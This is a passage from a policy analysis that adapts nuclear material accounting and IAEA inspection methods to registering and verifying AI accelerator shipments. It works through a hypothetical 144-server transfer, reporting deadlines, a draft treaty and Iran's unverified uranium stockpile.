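| Quantity (in place of weight) | 1,152 accelerators | 1,144 accelerators |
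| Serial numbers | 144 servers, 1,152 accelerators | 143 servers, 1,144 accelerators |
| Source of the data | M (read at site A) | M for the servers, N for the accelerators |

Most of the fields carry over to accelerators unchanged. Area codes, change codes, dates, the names of shipper and receiver, batch names and the status letter are not specific to uranium and would work for any goods that move between two places with accounts. A register could also keep the letters SD and RD, which the fixed format, the labelled format and the EU's regulation all use.

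Other fields need new content. The measurement point becomes a loading dock with a scanner. The description code keeps its structure, but it lists the chip model instead of the chemical form, "in a server", "in a rack" or "loose" instead of the container, and "working" or "faulty" instead of the irradiation status. The rule that one description must fit the whole batch still makes sense. If 100 of the servers held H100s and 44 held a newer chip, site A would report two batches.

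Weight is the only entry that has to be dropped for accelerators. Ten kilograms of accelerators could be a few powerful chips or a larger number of weak ones, so the regulator would learn almost nothing from the weight. Sites report the model and count instead. Uranium powder, by contrast, is recorded with an item count of zero and measured by weight. Sites do not need to enter H100-equivalents, because the regulator can calculate them from the model and count, using the same conversion table and precision for every site.

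Code 10 has no exact counterpart to serial numbers. For a batch of one fuel assembly, the batch name can serve as a serial number. For a batch of 20 drums, the entry gives a name for the whole batch, a count and a total weight, but does not list the drums. A register of accelerators could also report only a count. Matching would then show that a server is missing but not which one, and it would not reveal that a server had been swapped for an older one in transit. How many lines such a list should have is a separate question of cost and secrecy.

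The letter for the source of the data is useful for accelerators because, without it, nobody could distinguish a receiver that had checked its delivery from one that had copied the shipper's list. Staff at site B can scan the number on each server's chassis at the dock, but they would normally have to start the server before software could read the numbers of the accelerators inside. On 22 June, site B can therefore vouch for 143 servers, but for the accelerators it can only repeat what site A reported, which it marks with the letter N. Once site B has installed the servers and read the accelerators' numbers, it can change the letter to M.

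### An inquiry instead of an adjusting entry

Site B's entry in the table follows nuclear practice except that it reports the 143 servers site B counted. If the uranium rule were applied literally, site B would record the shipper's figures, 144 servers and 1,152 accelerators, and then enter a shipper/receiver difference of one server and eight accelerators.

The uranium rule exists because the receiver does not yet know the true quantity. Site B knows the number of servers within hours, without laboratory work. If it recorded 144, it would knowingly enter a false figure.

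The adjusting entry that follows would do more harm. Suppose that before the shipment site A held 20,000 accelerators and site B held 5,000, for a total of 25,000. After the shipment, site A's books show 18,848. If site B books 1,152 and then adjusts by eight, its books show 6,144, and the two sites together have 24,992. Every entry has a matching entry and a routine code, so no discrepancy remains open in the accounts, and eight accelerators have dropped out of the national total in the same way as the four kilograms of uranium.

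If site B reports only what arrived, its books also show 6,144. But the shipment is only partly matched, and the register still lists eight accelerators as "in transit", so the total remains 25,000. The missing server appears as an open item with a serial number, a last known location and a date, and it stays open until somebody explains what happened to it.

This treatment suits accelerators because staff count them rather than measure them. Investigating every small gap in uranium would waste time and might find nothing, since the four kilograms may be only measurement error. If a recount confirms a gap in the number of servers, a server is somewhere other than where the records place it, and someone can look for it. Years later, a repair shop or buyer may still come across its serial number, which uranium powder does not have.

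The IAEA handbook likewise says there should be no unexplained gap at item facilities. It lists incidents involving loss of control and accidental losses among the events that operators should have to report to the State authority, and also mentions investigation reports on such incidents.

The inquiry into the missing server could end in several ways, most of which fit Code 10's existing entries. If staff at site A find the server still in its rack, site A corrects its shipment from 144 to 143, and the pair closes. If staff at site B find it behind a pallet, site B corrects its receipt to 144. If it arrives on a later truck on 25 June, site B reports a second receipt, and the two receipts together match the one shipment.

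Theft is harder to record. Code 10's entry for accidental loss, LA, covers only a known quantity that an operational accident has destroyed or put beyond recovery. It would fit a server that burned with the truck carrying it. But theft is not an accident, and a stolen server could still be recovered. It is also unclear whose loss it would be, because site A has already taken the server off its books and site B never put it on. A register would need a code for "missing in transit" and a rule that names the party who must report it. The shipper is the better choice, because it handed the server to the carrier and can prove that it did. After the loss is reported, the serial number should stay on a list of missing hardware, so that the server can be identified if somebody tries to sell or repair it.

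Operators could rightly object if every mismatch led to a visit from the regulator, since people scan labels badly. But most scanning errors would probably be corrected the same day after a second scan, before the time limit for open shipments had passed. A regulator could also let the operator make the first inquiry and step in only if the item stays open. However, the operator should not have a code that removes a server from the accounts without explanation.

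A tolerance for small losses would not solve the problem either. One server out of 144 is only 0.7% of the shipment, but two such losses come to 16 H100s, the limit for an unmonitored site in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The regulator has to accept a tolerance for uranium because it can't be measured exactly. For servers, which can be counted exactly, a tolerance would let anyone steal up to the permitted amount.

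The DI code would still be useful for differences that nobody could have seen at the dock. Suppose site B starts the servers on 1 July and finds that one holds seven accelerators instead of eight, or that a serial number differs from site A's list. Site B should report the difference under that code with the date of 1 July, as a nuclear plant does when its laboratory results come in. The only change is that site B's entry would open an inquiry, whereas an entry for uranium normally closes the matter.

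Matching cannot detect false entries that agree with each other, and no code can fix this. In the example, one company runs both sites, and the same office could write both entries. To hide a server, the company could have site B report 144 arrivals, and the entries would match. Nuclear reports have the same limit when one operator owns both areas. Transit matching catches mistakes, thefts by outsiders, and thefts by employees who cannot alter the reports at both ends. Somebody has to count the servers at site B to catch an operator who lies at both ends.

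### Registers that follow sales

Most of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would record where chips are, but a chip register can also record who holds them. The seller reports each sale with the serial numbers, the buyer confirms the purchase, and the register transfers the accelerators from the seller's name to the buyer's. This is transit matching between companies instead of areas, and it could start when the manufacturer first sells the chips.

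Entries in such a register are better evidence than reports from two sites of one company, because the seller and the buyer are independent and have opposite interests. A buyer who has paid for 144 servers and received 143 is short by about $250,000 and will not confirm receiving all 144. This advantage disappears if the buyer is a front company that belongs to the seller or works with it.

The register would not record the June shipment, because the holder stays the same, and would show the missing server only if the operator chose to report a loss. The NRC's Form 741 covers both moves and legal changes. It has two separate action codes for cases in which a foreign country's legal claim on the material passes from one site to another while the material stays where it is.

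Both kinds of register face legal obstacles. The first is creating a duty to report. The NRC can demand a Form 741 because its rules apply to licensees. The IAEA handbook advises states to require anyone who possesses, uses, stores or transports nuclear material to be authorised, and to set conditions for domestic transfers by law. Companies generally do not need a licence to own accelerators, so a government that wanted reports from every holder would first need a law making holders answerable to some authority.

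Existing US export law would not fill this gap. Its rule on transfers within a country does not apply inside the United States, and the Commerce Department dropped the January 2025 rule that would have required an account of the chips at each facility. A US register of domestic sales or moves would therefore probably need a new statute, or a legal power outside export control that a court would accept for this purpose.

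When only one party to a transfer must report it, the NRC requires that party to fill in both halves of the form. This happens mostly with imports, because the NRC does not regulate foreign shippers. A chip register could do the same for small buyers by letting the seller report both the sale and the receipt. The accounts would be complete, but the receipt would no longer confirm the sale, because the seller would have reported both.

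US agencies also need the Office of Management and Budget to clear the form. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid control number from that office. The notice on Form 741 estimates 1 hour and 15 minutes per response. At that rate, the two entries for the June shipment of about $36 million in hardware would take about two and a half hours. Clearance is a procedural step and would not stop a register that had a proper legal basis.

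Confidentiality is a more serious concern, because a list of sales shows who is building computing capacity and how fast. Operators would want a legal guarantee that competitors could not obtain it. Nuclear operators have some protection of this kind. The NRC treats unclassified Form 741 reports as proprietary information, which operators may ask it to withhold from the public. For spent fuel, it also protects the shipping date until ten days after the shipment has arrived. The shipping dates of servers moved on public roads would need similar protection, at least until site B had counted the servers.

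## When a move must be reported: before, at once or a month later

Under nuclear rules, both entries for the June shipment could reach the IAEA as late as 30 July. By then the servers would have been at site B for more than five weeks. Other rules set much shorter deadlines, and one proposal for accelerators would require notice before the truck leaves.

### The IAEA's monthly deadline

A state normally has 30 days from the end of the month in which a change occurred to send the inventory change report. Cain and colleagues give the example of a change on 17 June, which must be reported by 30 July. The June shipment left site A on the same date, so site A's entry could arrive 43 days after the servers left, and site B's entry 38 days after it received them.

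The reporting lag depends on the day of the month when the change happens. A change on 30 June must be reported by 30 July, 30 days later. A change on 1 July must be reported by 30 August, 60 days later, which is the longest lag the rule allows. If servers left site A on 30 June and reached site B on 1 July, the IAEA could have the shipment report for a month before it got the receipt report, even though neither was late. The time limit in transit matching has to allow for this gap.

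The reporting period sometimes starts after the material has moved. Under the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Provision of Information to the IAEA* (2016), it runs from the month in which the changes "occurred or were established". If uranium arrives in June and a laboratory finds a shipper/receiver difference in July, the difference counts as a July change and must be reported by 30 August.

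Part of the delay is administrative, because the State authority has to correct errors in the operator's data and convert it to Code 10, and other government offices may have to approve the report before it goes to the IAEA. The IAEA judges punctuality by the date the State authority sends the report, and it lists significant delays in its annual safeguards report. According to the IAEA guide, reports are often late because somebody in the approval chain does not know the procedure or the deadline. Monthly reporting also keeps the number of reports down, since all of a busy area's changes for a calendar month can go into one report.

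The delay is tolerable because most nuclear material would take a long time to turn into a weapon. The IAEA's safeguards glossary estimates that converting low-enriched uranium into metal weapon components would take three to twelve months. For plutonium that is already metal, the estimate is seven to ten days, so a monthly report would come too late and the IAEA has to rely on inspections and faster sources of information. An accelerator needs no conversion and can start computing as soon as somebody installs it and switches it on.

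Under the model safeguards agreement, a state must notify the IAEA before it exports more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material, normally at least two weeks before the operator prepares the material for shipping. Inspectors can then check and seal the material before it leaves the country. Once it has left, another state is responsible for it, usually under a different agreement. After a domestic move, the material is still under the same agreement and inspectors can check it at its new location, so the IAEA can wait for the monthly report.

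### The next-day rule in the United States

The United States requires much faster reports from its own licensees. Its rule for material under IAEA safeguards, reproduced in eCFR's *Inventory change reports*, gives the shipper until the close of business on the next working day and the receiver ten days from the material's arrival. A parallel rule, reproduced by FindLaw, sets the same deadlines for any licensee that ships or receives at least one gram of plutonium, uranium-235 or uranium-233.

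The reports go into the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System, a national database that the Department of Energy maintains and that has processed reports since 1965. The NRC explained in the Federal Register (2008) that it uses the data to oversee licensees, and that the US government uses the same data for the reports it owes under treaties, including those to the IAEA. Under such a system, a national regulator would learn of the June shipment on 18 June, while the IAEA might not receive the same information until 30 July.

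The shipper can report quickly because it knows what it has loaded. The receiver probably gets longer because it has to unpack and check the delivery. Under the US rules, most changes inside a site, such as losses from radioactive decay or normal operations, are less urgent than moves and can wait until the licensee's periodic balance report.

Before 2009, the deadlines for plutonium and enriched uranium appeared only in the NRC's instructions, not in its regulations. One regulation required certain licensees to report transfers "promptly", and the NRC replaced this word with the next-working-day deadline to remove the ambiguity. A rule for accelerators should set a specific deadline from the start, because an operator with something to hide could argue for weeks about what "promptly" means.

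Fast deadlines did not keep all records current, according to the same Federal Register notice. In 2001, auditors found that the Department of Energy could not fully account for material it had lent or leased to licensees. The NRC then checked its own licensees and found that some had not updated their inventories in the database for years or decades. Many held too little to have to file an annual report and rarely shipped or received material, and over time their staff forgot that the database existed. Since 2009, any licensee with at least one gram has had to report its stock every year.

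A register of accelerators would have the same weakness if only moves triggered reports. A company could buy 20 servers, leave them in their racks for four years and never have to file a report. The regulator would not know whether the servers were still there or the company had stopped reporting. The regulator would therefore need periodic stock reports as well as a deadline for reporting moves.

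### Where the IAEA gets faster information

The IAEA supplements monthly reports with declarations that some operators file in an electronic mailbox, a secure store of data for inspectors. A fuel plant might enter its receipts, shipments, finished products and material in process every day. The declarations go to the IAEA by encrypted message or stay at the plant until an inspector collects them. In either case, the operator cannot change or remove a declaration once it is in the mailbox.

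The IAEA combines the mailbox with short-notice random inspections. When inspectors arrive, they compare the plant with the latest declaration, which the operator filed before it knew they were coming. The state still sends its monthly report, because the mailbox holds the operator's data and does not replace the state's accounts.

This arrangement would also make it harder to borrow servers from site B before an inspection of site A. Under a monthly deadline, an operator that borrows servers can leave the move unreported unless the inspectors ask about the extra servers, and then say that the report will follow at the end of July. With same-day declarations, the move has to be in the mailbox when the inspectors arrive, and a missing entry is already a violation.

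The IAEA receives some information before a move. Operators give it an annual programme with dates for inventories, refuelling and other shutdowns, so inspectors know roughly when fuel will move. States with an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access, can also agree to send data about a site more quickly. Examples in the IAEA guide include nuclear material transfers, crane movements and movements of empty spent-fuel casks. The arrival of an empty cask at a reactor suggests that somebody is about to load spent fuel, even though the cask contains nothing to account for. For a data center, a booking with a haulage company or a planned shutdown of several rows of servers would be a similar sign.

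A state must send a special report within 72 hours of an unusual event, such as a possible loss of nuclear material, and must report an unexpectedly broken IAEA seal immediately. If the same rule applied to accelerators, site B's count of 143 servers on 22 June would require a special report by 25 June. The treaty body would then learn of the missing server five weeks before the ordinary reports were due, but only if site B reported its count honestly.

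### Fourteen days' notice in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty of November 2025 requires notice before a domestic move. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The requirement is in Article V, which deals mainly with "covered chip clusters", sets of chips with more computing capacity or more accelerator memory than 16 H100s. The chips may be in one place, connected by fast links or networked to work together. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building form such a cluster, but two do not.

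Each state would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find these clusters, bring them into declared facilities that inspectors can monitor, and give a register of them to the Coalition Technical Body, the inspectorate the treaty would create. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days.

The rule for moves is stricter. A state must give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international, and the transfer may not begin until the technical body has approved it. Inspectors must have the chance to observe. The draft exempts emergency moves made for safety or security reasons, but the state must notify the technical body and the treaty's governing council as soon as practicable, and the technical body then checks that the move took place as reported. Article VI adds a presumption of approval for transfers within or between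 member states, so refusals should be rare.

The draft's fourteen days is about the notice that nuclear agreements require for exports, so it treats a move between two sites much as the IAEA treats a shipment abroad. Scher and colleagues argue that, with current technology, inspectors cannot verify how chips are being used without knowing where they are. On this view, accelerators at an unknown location are a danger even if they never leave the country.

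The operator need not lose any computing time during the notice period, because the servers can keep running at site A until the day of the move. They are offline only during transport and installation, as they would be without the rule. But the operator can no longer move hardware at short notice, for example when a customer suddenly needs capacity elsewhere.

Article V's notice rule has no minimum size. Read literally, it would make a technician wait two weeks before taking a single faulty accelerator to a repair shop across town. The fault would not exempt the technician, because the draft treats broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Yet the same article lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and leave many details to later annexes, which could exempt small moves or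 let operators announce a month of repairs in one notice.

The second problem is that advance notice shows only what an operator plans to send, and the draft sets no deadline for confirming that a domestic shipment has arrived. For international transfers, both states must coordinate with the technical body on receipt. If no inspector watched the June shipment and the technical body had not asked for chain-of-custody records, the missing server might go unnoticed until the next update of the register. Updates can be as much as 90 days apart, so the register alone could be slower than the IAEA's monthly reports.

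### The June shipment under each rule

The table shows the latest permitted dates for the June shipment if each rule applied to accelerators. It assumes that 18 June is a working day.

| Rule | Shipment on 17 June | Arrival on 22 June | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, Article V | Notice by 3 June, approval before departure | No separate deadline; next update of the register | Treaty body |
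| Same-day declaration, as at some fuel plants | 17 June | 22 June | International inspectors |
| US domestic rule | 18 June | 2 July | National database |
| IAEA special report | None | 25 June, because a server is missing | IAEA |
| IAEA inventory change report | 30 July | 30 July | IAEA |

The earliest and latest dates for the shipment are 57 days apart. How much this gap matters depends on what the accelerators could be used for in that time.

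### How much computing fits into the delay

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations. They assume eight-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. The June shipment is 72 times as large (1,152 ÷ 16). In the 43 days between 17 June and 30 July, it could therefore perform:

72 × 10^22 × 43 ÷ 7.3 ≈ 4.2 × 10^24 operations

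This total is more than four times the draft's limit of 10^24, which the shipment would reach after about ten days. With 16-bit arithmetic it would take about twenty days, because H100s perform 16-bit operations half as fast as eight-bit ones, and the draft counts each eight-bit operation in full.

Over the same 43 days, the eight missing accelerators could perform about 3 × 10^22 operations, three times the level at which a training run would need approval and monitoring. They would take four years to reach the level at which a run would be banned.

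| Time without a report | All 1,152 accelerators | The eight missing accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 × 10^23 | 7 × 10^20 |
| 10 days | 1 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^21 |
| 43 days | 4 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^22 |
| 60 days | 6 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

The draft's limit is lower, at 10^23 operations, for further training of models that existed before the treaty. The shipped chips could reach this limit in about a day. Anyone can download the weights of many such models, so a violator would not have to train a model from scratch.

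These figures overstate what the operator could do, because the servers spend five days in transit and then need installation. If they ran only from 22 June to 30 July, they would perform about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. Even if installation took another two weeks, the total would be about 2.4 × 10^24, still more than twice the limit.

The calculation also assumes that the servers went somewhere other than site B. At a monitored site, inspectors could detect a banned training run even if the paperwork had not arrived. If the operator took the servers to a secret warehouse, it would probably report nothing or claim that they had reached site B, whatever the reporting deadline.

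A deadline still matters in this case because it determines when a failure to report becomes a violation. Suppose an inspector visits site A on 22 June and finds empty racks where 144 servers used to be. Under the monthly rule, the operator could correctly say that the report is not due until 30 July. Under the next-day rule, the report would be overdue, and the inspector could demand an explanation when the servers had done little or no computing.

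### A deadline that fits accelerators

Larger shipments need faster reports because they can reach 10^24 operations sooner. At the rate used by Scher and colleagues, the time in days is about 11,700 divided by the shipment's size in H100-equivalents. A shipment of 100 takes 117 days, the June shipment takes ten, and a shipment of 10,000 takes a little over one.

Monthly reports might be enough for small shipments, because fewer than about 195 H100-equivalents could not reach the ban's threshold within 60 days, the longest lag under the IAEA's rule. But any size limit would have to apply to the total sent to one destination over a period, just as the EU adds up twelve months of nuclear shipments to France. Otherwise, an operator could split the June shipment of 1,152 accelerators into six loads of 24 servers, or 192 accelerators each, and every load would fall under the limit.

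A simpler rule would require a report by the next working day for every move between campuses above a low limit, such as 16 H100-equivalents. Smaller moves, mostly repairs, could go into a monthly report, as long as the regulator adds them up too. Reporting sooner takes staff no longer, since they have to scan the servers at the dock anyway. Operators of large fleets would lose the convenience of putting all their moves into one monthly file, but software could probably prepare the daily entries.

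US rules give a receiver of nuclear material ten days to report, which would be too long for accelerators. The June shipment could perform about 10^24 operations in that time, which is the amount the draft bans. Site B could report its count of servers by the next working day and add the accelerators' serial numbers later. A missing server should be reported as soon as a recount confirms that it is missing, and within the 72 hours that the IAEA allows for a possible loss.

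Next-day reports leave a gap at weekends. If a truck leaves on a Friday, its report is due on Monday evening. In those three days, 1,152 accelerators can perform about 3 × 10^23 operations, which is less than a third of what a banned new run needs but exceeds the limit for further training of an existing model. A shipment of 10,000 could in theory pass 10^24 operations before Monday, but nobody is likely to move and connect that many accelerators over a weekend.

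Speed is therefore a weak reason to require 14 days' notice for a move like the June shipment. The stronger reason is that notice would let inspectors watch the move. An inspector who counted the servers as they left site A would have known on 17 June whether the truck carried 144 or 143. This does not settle whether an outside body should have a veto over domestic moves.

Any fixed deadline would also become less strict over time. If the 144 servers held chips three times as fast as the H100, they would reach 10^24 operations in a little over three days. Better training methods have a similar effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability have fallen by a factor of three each year. At that pace, after two years the June shipment could do in about 27 hours what takes it ten days now. The draft would restrict AI research partly to prevent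 this. If a register came without such restrictions, its deadlines would need regular review.

Who receives the report matters as much as the date. Under the next-day rule in the United States, reports go to the US government, which is enough if the purpose is to stop theft or smuggling. Under a treaty, other countries would also want to know that the government itself was not hiding a training run, and a national database would not reassure them if its data reached them six weeks later. Same-day declarations in a mailbox would work better. The data could stay at site B until an inspector came, so the treaty body would not need a daily record of every company's hardware. The operator also could not rewrite its entries after learning of the visit.

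## How the records are checked against what is physically there

Matching cannot reveal that both entries for the June shipment are false if they agree with each other, so somebody has to compare the records with the servers in the building. In nuclear safeguards, the operator first compares its records with the material on site, and inspectors then test the operator's result.

### Book inventory and material unaccounted for

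The operator starts by working out the book inventory, which is what should be there:

book inventory = PB + X − Y

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the sum of the increases and Y the sum of the decreases. The operator then carries out a physical inventory taking, which means counting or measuring everything in the area on a given date. This produces the ending physical inventory, PE. The gap between the two figures is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

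MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

A positive MUF means the operator found less than the books show. Suppose site B counted 5,000 accelerators on 31 March, received the June shipment, had no other changes and counted again on 30 September.

| What happened at site B | Book inventory | Count on 30 September | MUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reported the 1,144 accelerators that arrived and lost none | 6,144 | 6,144 | 0 |
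| It reported 1,144, and somebody later stole a server | 6,144 | 6,136 | 8 |
| It falsely reported 1,152 arrivals | 6,152 | 6,144 | 8 |

In the first case, the server that disappeared on the road stays in the register as an open shipment and does not affect site B's MUF. In the third case, site B's false receipt matches site A's report, so no shipment stays open and the gap shows up only in the count.

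The ending count of one period is the opening count of the next, which helps distinguish miscounts from losses. If staff overlook a server in September and find it at the next count, the MUF is 8 in the first period and −8 in the second, so the running total returns to zero. If the server was stolen, the MUF is 8 and then zero, and the running total stays at 8.

At an item facility, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and the IAEA glossary treats any other figure as a problem to investigate. Bulk plants normally have a nonzero MUF because their measurements are uncertain. For closing the material balance, the glossary gives an expected measurement uncertainty (standard deviation) of 0.3% at a uranium fuel factory and 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant.

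These percentages can amount to a lot of material. If a reprocessing plant closes a balance on 5,000 kilograms of plutonium, 1% is 50 kilograms, while the IAEA uses 8 kilograms as its benchmark for a first nuclear weapon. A thief inside the plant could take several times those 8 kilograms, and the loss might be attributed to measurement error. Measurement error could not explain missing accelerators.

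An operator can still bring the material unaccounted for (MUF) to zero dishonestly by falsely reporting that it shredded eight accelerators, which would lower the book inventory to match the count. Safeguards specialists call such unverified entries "MUF tuners", and waste and discards are the usual examples. An inspector therefore needs to watch the shredding or examine what is left. The operator could also write the book figure of 6,152 in its own September count, although only 6,144 accelerators were there. The records would then be consistent, and an inspector would have to check the hardware to find that eight accelerators were missing.

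### How inspectors test the operator's count

Inspectors first update the book inventory from their previous visit, using the facility's records and papers such as delivery notes, and compare those records with the state's reports. They then verify the physical inventory during the operator's own count or soon afterwards, working from the operator's list of items. They count items, or weigh and sample bulk material, much as the operator does.

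Inspectors cannot always see every item. Some power reactors run for about 18 months between refuellings, and operators do not open the core for inspections during that time. The IAEA can then rely on a seal that has been in place since the last verification, and inspectors check the fuel when the core is next opened. The same approach could suit a data center during a long training run. Inspectors could read the identifiers in a row of servers, seal the row and return when the run is over.

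A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container since the inspector left, but it does not lock the container. Some IAEA seals contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop of optical fibre and logs each opening. Others have no electronics, and inspectors identify them by a number and unique marks on the body. Inspectors also have to examine the container and the way the seal is attached, because somebody could cut through the back wall and leave the seal on the door intact. For accelerators, seals would work best on crates of spare servers, because technicians open working racks for repairs and would break a seal each time.

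Between visits, inspectors use cameras and seals to maintain what they call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that a verified item is still the same item in the same place. A camera failure does not prove that anything is missing, but it breaks the record, and inspectors may have to count again.

An operator can make inspectors count the same servers twice by moving them between sites. Suppose the operator sends all 144 servers to a secret warehouse in June and reports that they reached site B. Site B's books then show 6,152 accelerators, but the site holds 5,000. Before inspectors visit site B, the operator borrows 144 servers from site A, and it returns them before the inspectors reach site A. Both counts match the books, but the inspectors have counted 25,000 accelerators at two sites that together hold 23,848.

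To detect whether an operator is moving the same material between sites so that it is counted twice, the IAEA inspects two or more facilities at the same time or within a short period. If data centers were inspected this way, one of the two sites would be 1,152 accelerators short. The IAEA normally announces a routine inspection at least 24 hours ahead where a facility holds plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week ahead elsewhere. A week is enough time to move the 144 servers that hold those accelerators. The IAEA may carry out some routine inspections without notice, and at fuel plants it can replace simultaneous visits with random ones at short notice, which need fewer inspectors on any one day.

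The borrowed servers would have the wrong serial numbers for site B, so the operator would have to forge 144 chassis labels and falsify what the software reads from 1,152 accelerators. An inspector who only counted chassis would miss the substitution, so simultaneous visits would still be worthwhile.

### Iran's uranium since June 2025

Iran's case shows what remains of a nuclear accounting system when a state stops reporting and inspectors cannot count the material. On 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, Iran's foreign minister wrote to the IAEA that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, replied the same day that Iran must declare any transfer of nuclear material from a safeguarded facility to another location in the country (IAEA, 2025).

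Grossi was asking for the report of a domestic transfer. Under the usual deadline, the report of a June move would have been due by 30 July. But by 3 September Iran had sent no accounting reports on any safeguarded facility since the attacks, according to the IAEA (2025), and inspectors had visited only one, the Bushehr power plant. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade* explains that Iran also owed a special report on the location and condition of its material. This report is required after an attack on a nuclear site, whether or not the operator has moved anything.

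Iran and the IAEA signed an understanding on inspections and notifications in Cairo on 9 September 2025, and inspectors returned to several undamaged sites. On 20 November, the IAEA's board of governors passed a resolution requiring Iran to provide precise accounting information without delay (IAEA, 2025). Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an unofficial Persian text of the IAEA's latest report.

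Iran's stockpile includes 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, close to the 90% usual for weapons. Grossi has said that this could be enough for ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. IAEA guidelines call for inspectors to verify such material every month. In February 2026, after eight months without access to the bombed sites, the IAEA could give no information on the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). It had turned to commercial satellite images, which showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran kept enriched material, and activity at two enrichment sites, Natanz and Fordow. Without access to the enrichment sites, the IAEA could not confirm the purpose of the activity there.

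A second war began at the end of February 2026. In June the IAEA called verification "long overdue", as Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* reported, and in September its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. In its latest report, of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. It cannot locate the 440.9 kilograms or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium.

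The report does not accuse Iran of diverting the material. Grossi said in June that there was a widespread impression that the stock had stayed where it was before the attacks, near an enrichment plant at Isfahan. But the IAEA does not know that plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on 13 June 2025. Iran argues that it cannot return to normal inspections while the United States threatens further attacks on its nuclear sites.

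For the MUF formula, the IAEA has an old book inventory, no reports of increases or decreases, and no ending count, so the MUF is unknown. Putting it at 440.9 kilograms would wrongly assume that inspectors had looked and found nothing. A transfer report in June 2025 would have given inspectors an address to visit, which is much more than they have now, but they would still have had to go there to check the material.

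A similar gap in a register of accelerators would be easier to repair in one respect, because inspectors who regained access could read the serial numbers and establish within days which accelerators were still there. The serial numbers would not show what the accelerators had computed during the gap. If the treaty limited training runs, inspectors might account for every accelerator without detecting a violation that occurred in that period.

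### An inspection scheme for accelerators

A scheme for accelerators could combine the methods that inspectors use for nuclear material and missiles. Every accelerator would need a unique identifier. States would declare each one's type and location to an international body, along with the machines that make the chips. Accelerators would be allowed only in factories, data centers, storage sites and destruction plants, or in transit between two of these places for a limited time.

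Under the rule on permitted places, inspectors who found 144 servers in an undeclared warehouse would not need to prove what the servers were for, because keeping them there would itself be a violation. The time limit would apply similarly to servers in transit. If it were ten days, the server missing from the June shipment would be in violation from 28 June, and its owner could no longer excuse it as late.

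Inspectors would look for missing accelerators by picking identifiers at random from the register and asking the operator to show them the hardware. They would look for hidden ones by searching the building for accelerators that the register did not list. This would involve counting the accelerators in the server rooms, looking into rooms declared as offices or storage, and comparing the building with its plans. Somebody would have to watch the exits during the search, or staff could wheel servers from an unsearched room into one already searched.

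The rules could require a site to keep each accelerator for a minimum period after it arrived, so that the operator could not answer every request by claiming that the accelerator chosen for inspection had just left. Inspectors would also need to be present when a plant destroyed old accelerators, so that an operator could not explain a missing one by claiming it had been destroyed. The scheme would also need random inspections at short notice and a right to visit suspicious places that no state had declared.

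Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a simpler version that governments could begin with. International inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips stay there. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if states granted access, while most of the more technical methods they survey need years of development. They make the large assumption that there is strong political will.

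They would rather follow chips from a known starting point than search for secret data centers, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so a violator may not need a single conspicuous building. Tracking chips this way depends on a sound starting point. If smugglers take chips before anyone registers them, no later count at site A or site B will show that they are missing.

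Monitoring the entrances would save much of the counting, because after one full count inspectors would only need to know what went in and out. Nuclear facilities can use radiation detectors at a gateway to notice passing fuel, but these would not detect accelerators. A camera at the loading dock would record a truck and some crates but not what was inside, so somebody would have to open the crates, X-ray them or scan the servers. Someone could also carry a loose accelerator out by another door, since it is much lighter than an eight-accelerator server.

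Camera footage is more useful when it can be compared with transfer reports, because footage alone doesn't show whether a shipment was declared. The IAEA already has systems that automatically match an operator's declared events with events recorded by equipment in the plant. Similarly, software could compare each truck filmed at site A's dock with the register. For the truck on 17 June, it would find a declared shipment of 144 servers. If a truck had no entry, the software could alert an inspector that day.

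### What a sample of 300 can find

Inspectors could find a large diversion by checking a random sample of the declared accelerators. Suppose an operator has declared 100,000 accelerators and 1,000 are absent. Each accelerator sampled has a 99% chance of being present, so the chance that all 300 in a sample are present is about 0.99^300, or 4.9%. A sample of 300 therefore has about a 95% chance of including at least one absent accelerator.

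The IAEA glossary gives a formula for the size of the sample:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Inspectors can calculate how many items to check with the formula n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the total number of items, D is the number of missing or falsified items they want to be able to detect, and β is the chance they accept of finding none of those. With N = 100,000, D = 1,000 and β = 0.05, n is 299.1, so they would check 300 items. The IAEA's usual medium and high detection probabilities are 50% and 90%, which correspond to β = 0.5 and β = 0.1.

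| Absent from 100,000 | Sample for 50% | Sample for 90% | Sample for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| 100 | 691 | 2,277 | 2,952 |
| 8 | 8,300 | 25,011 | 31,235 |

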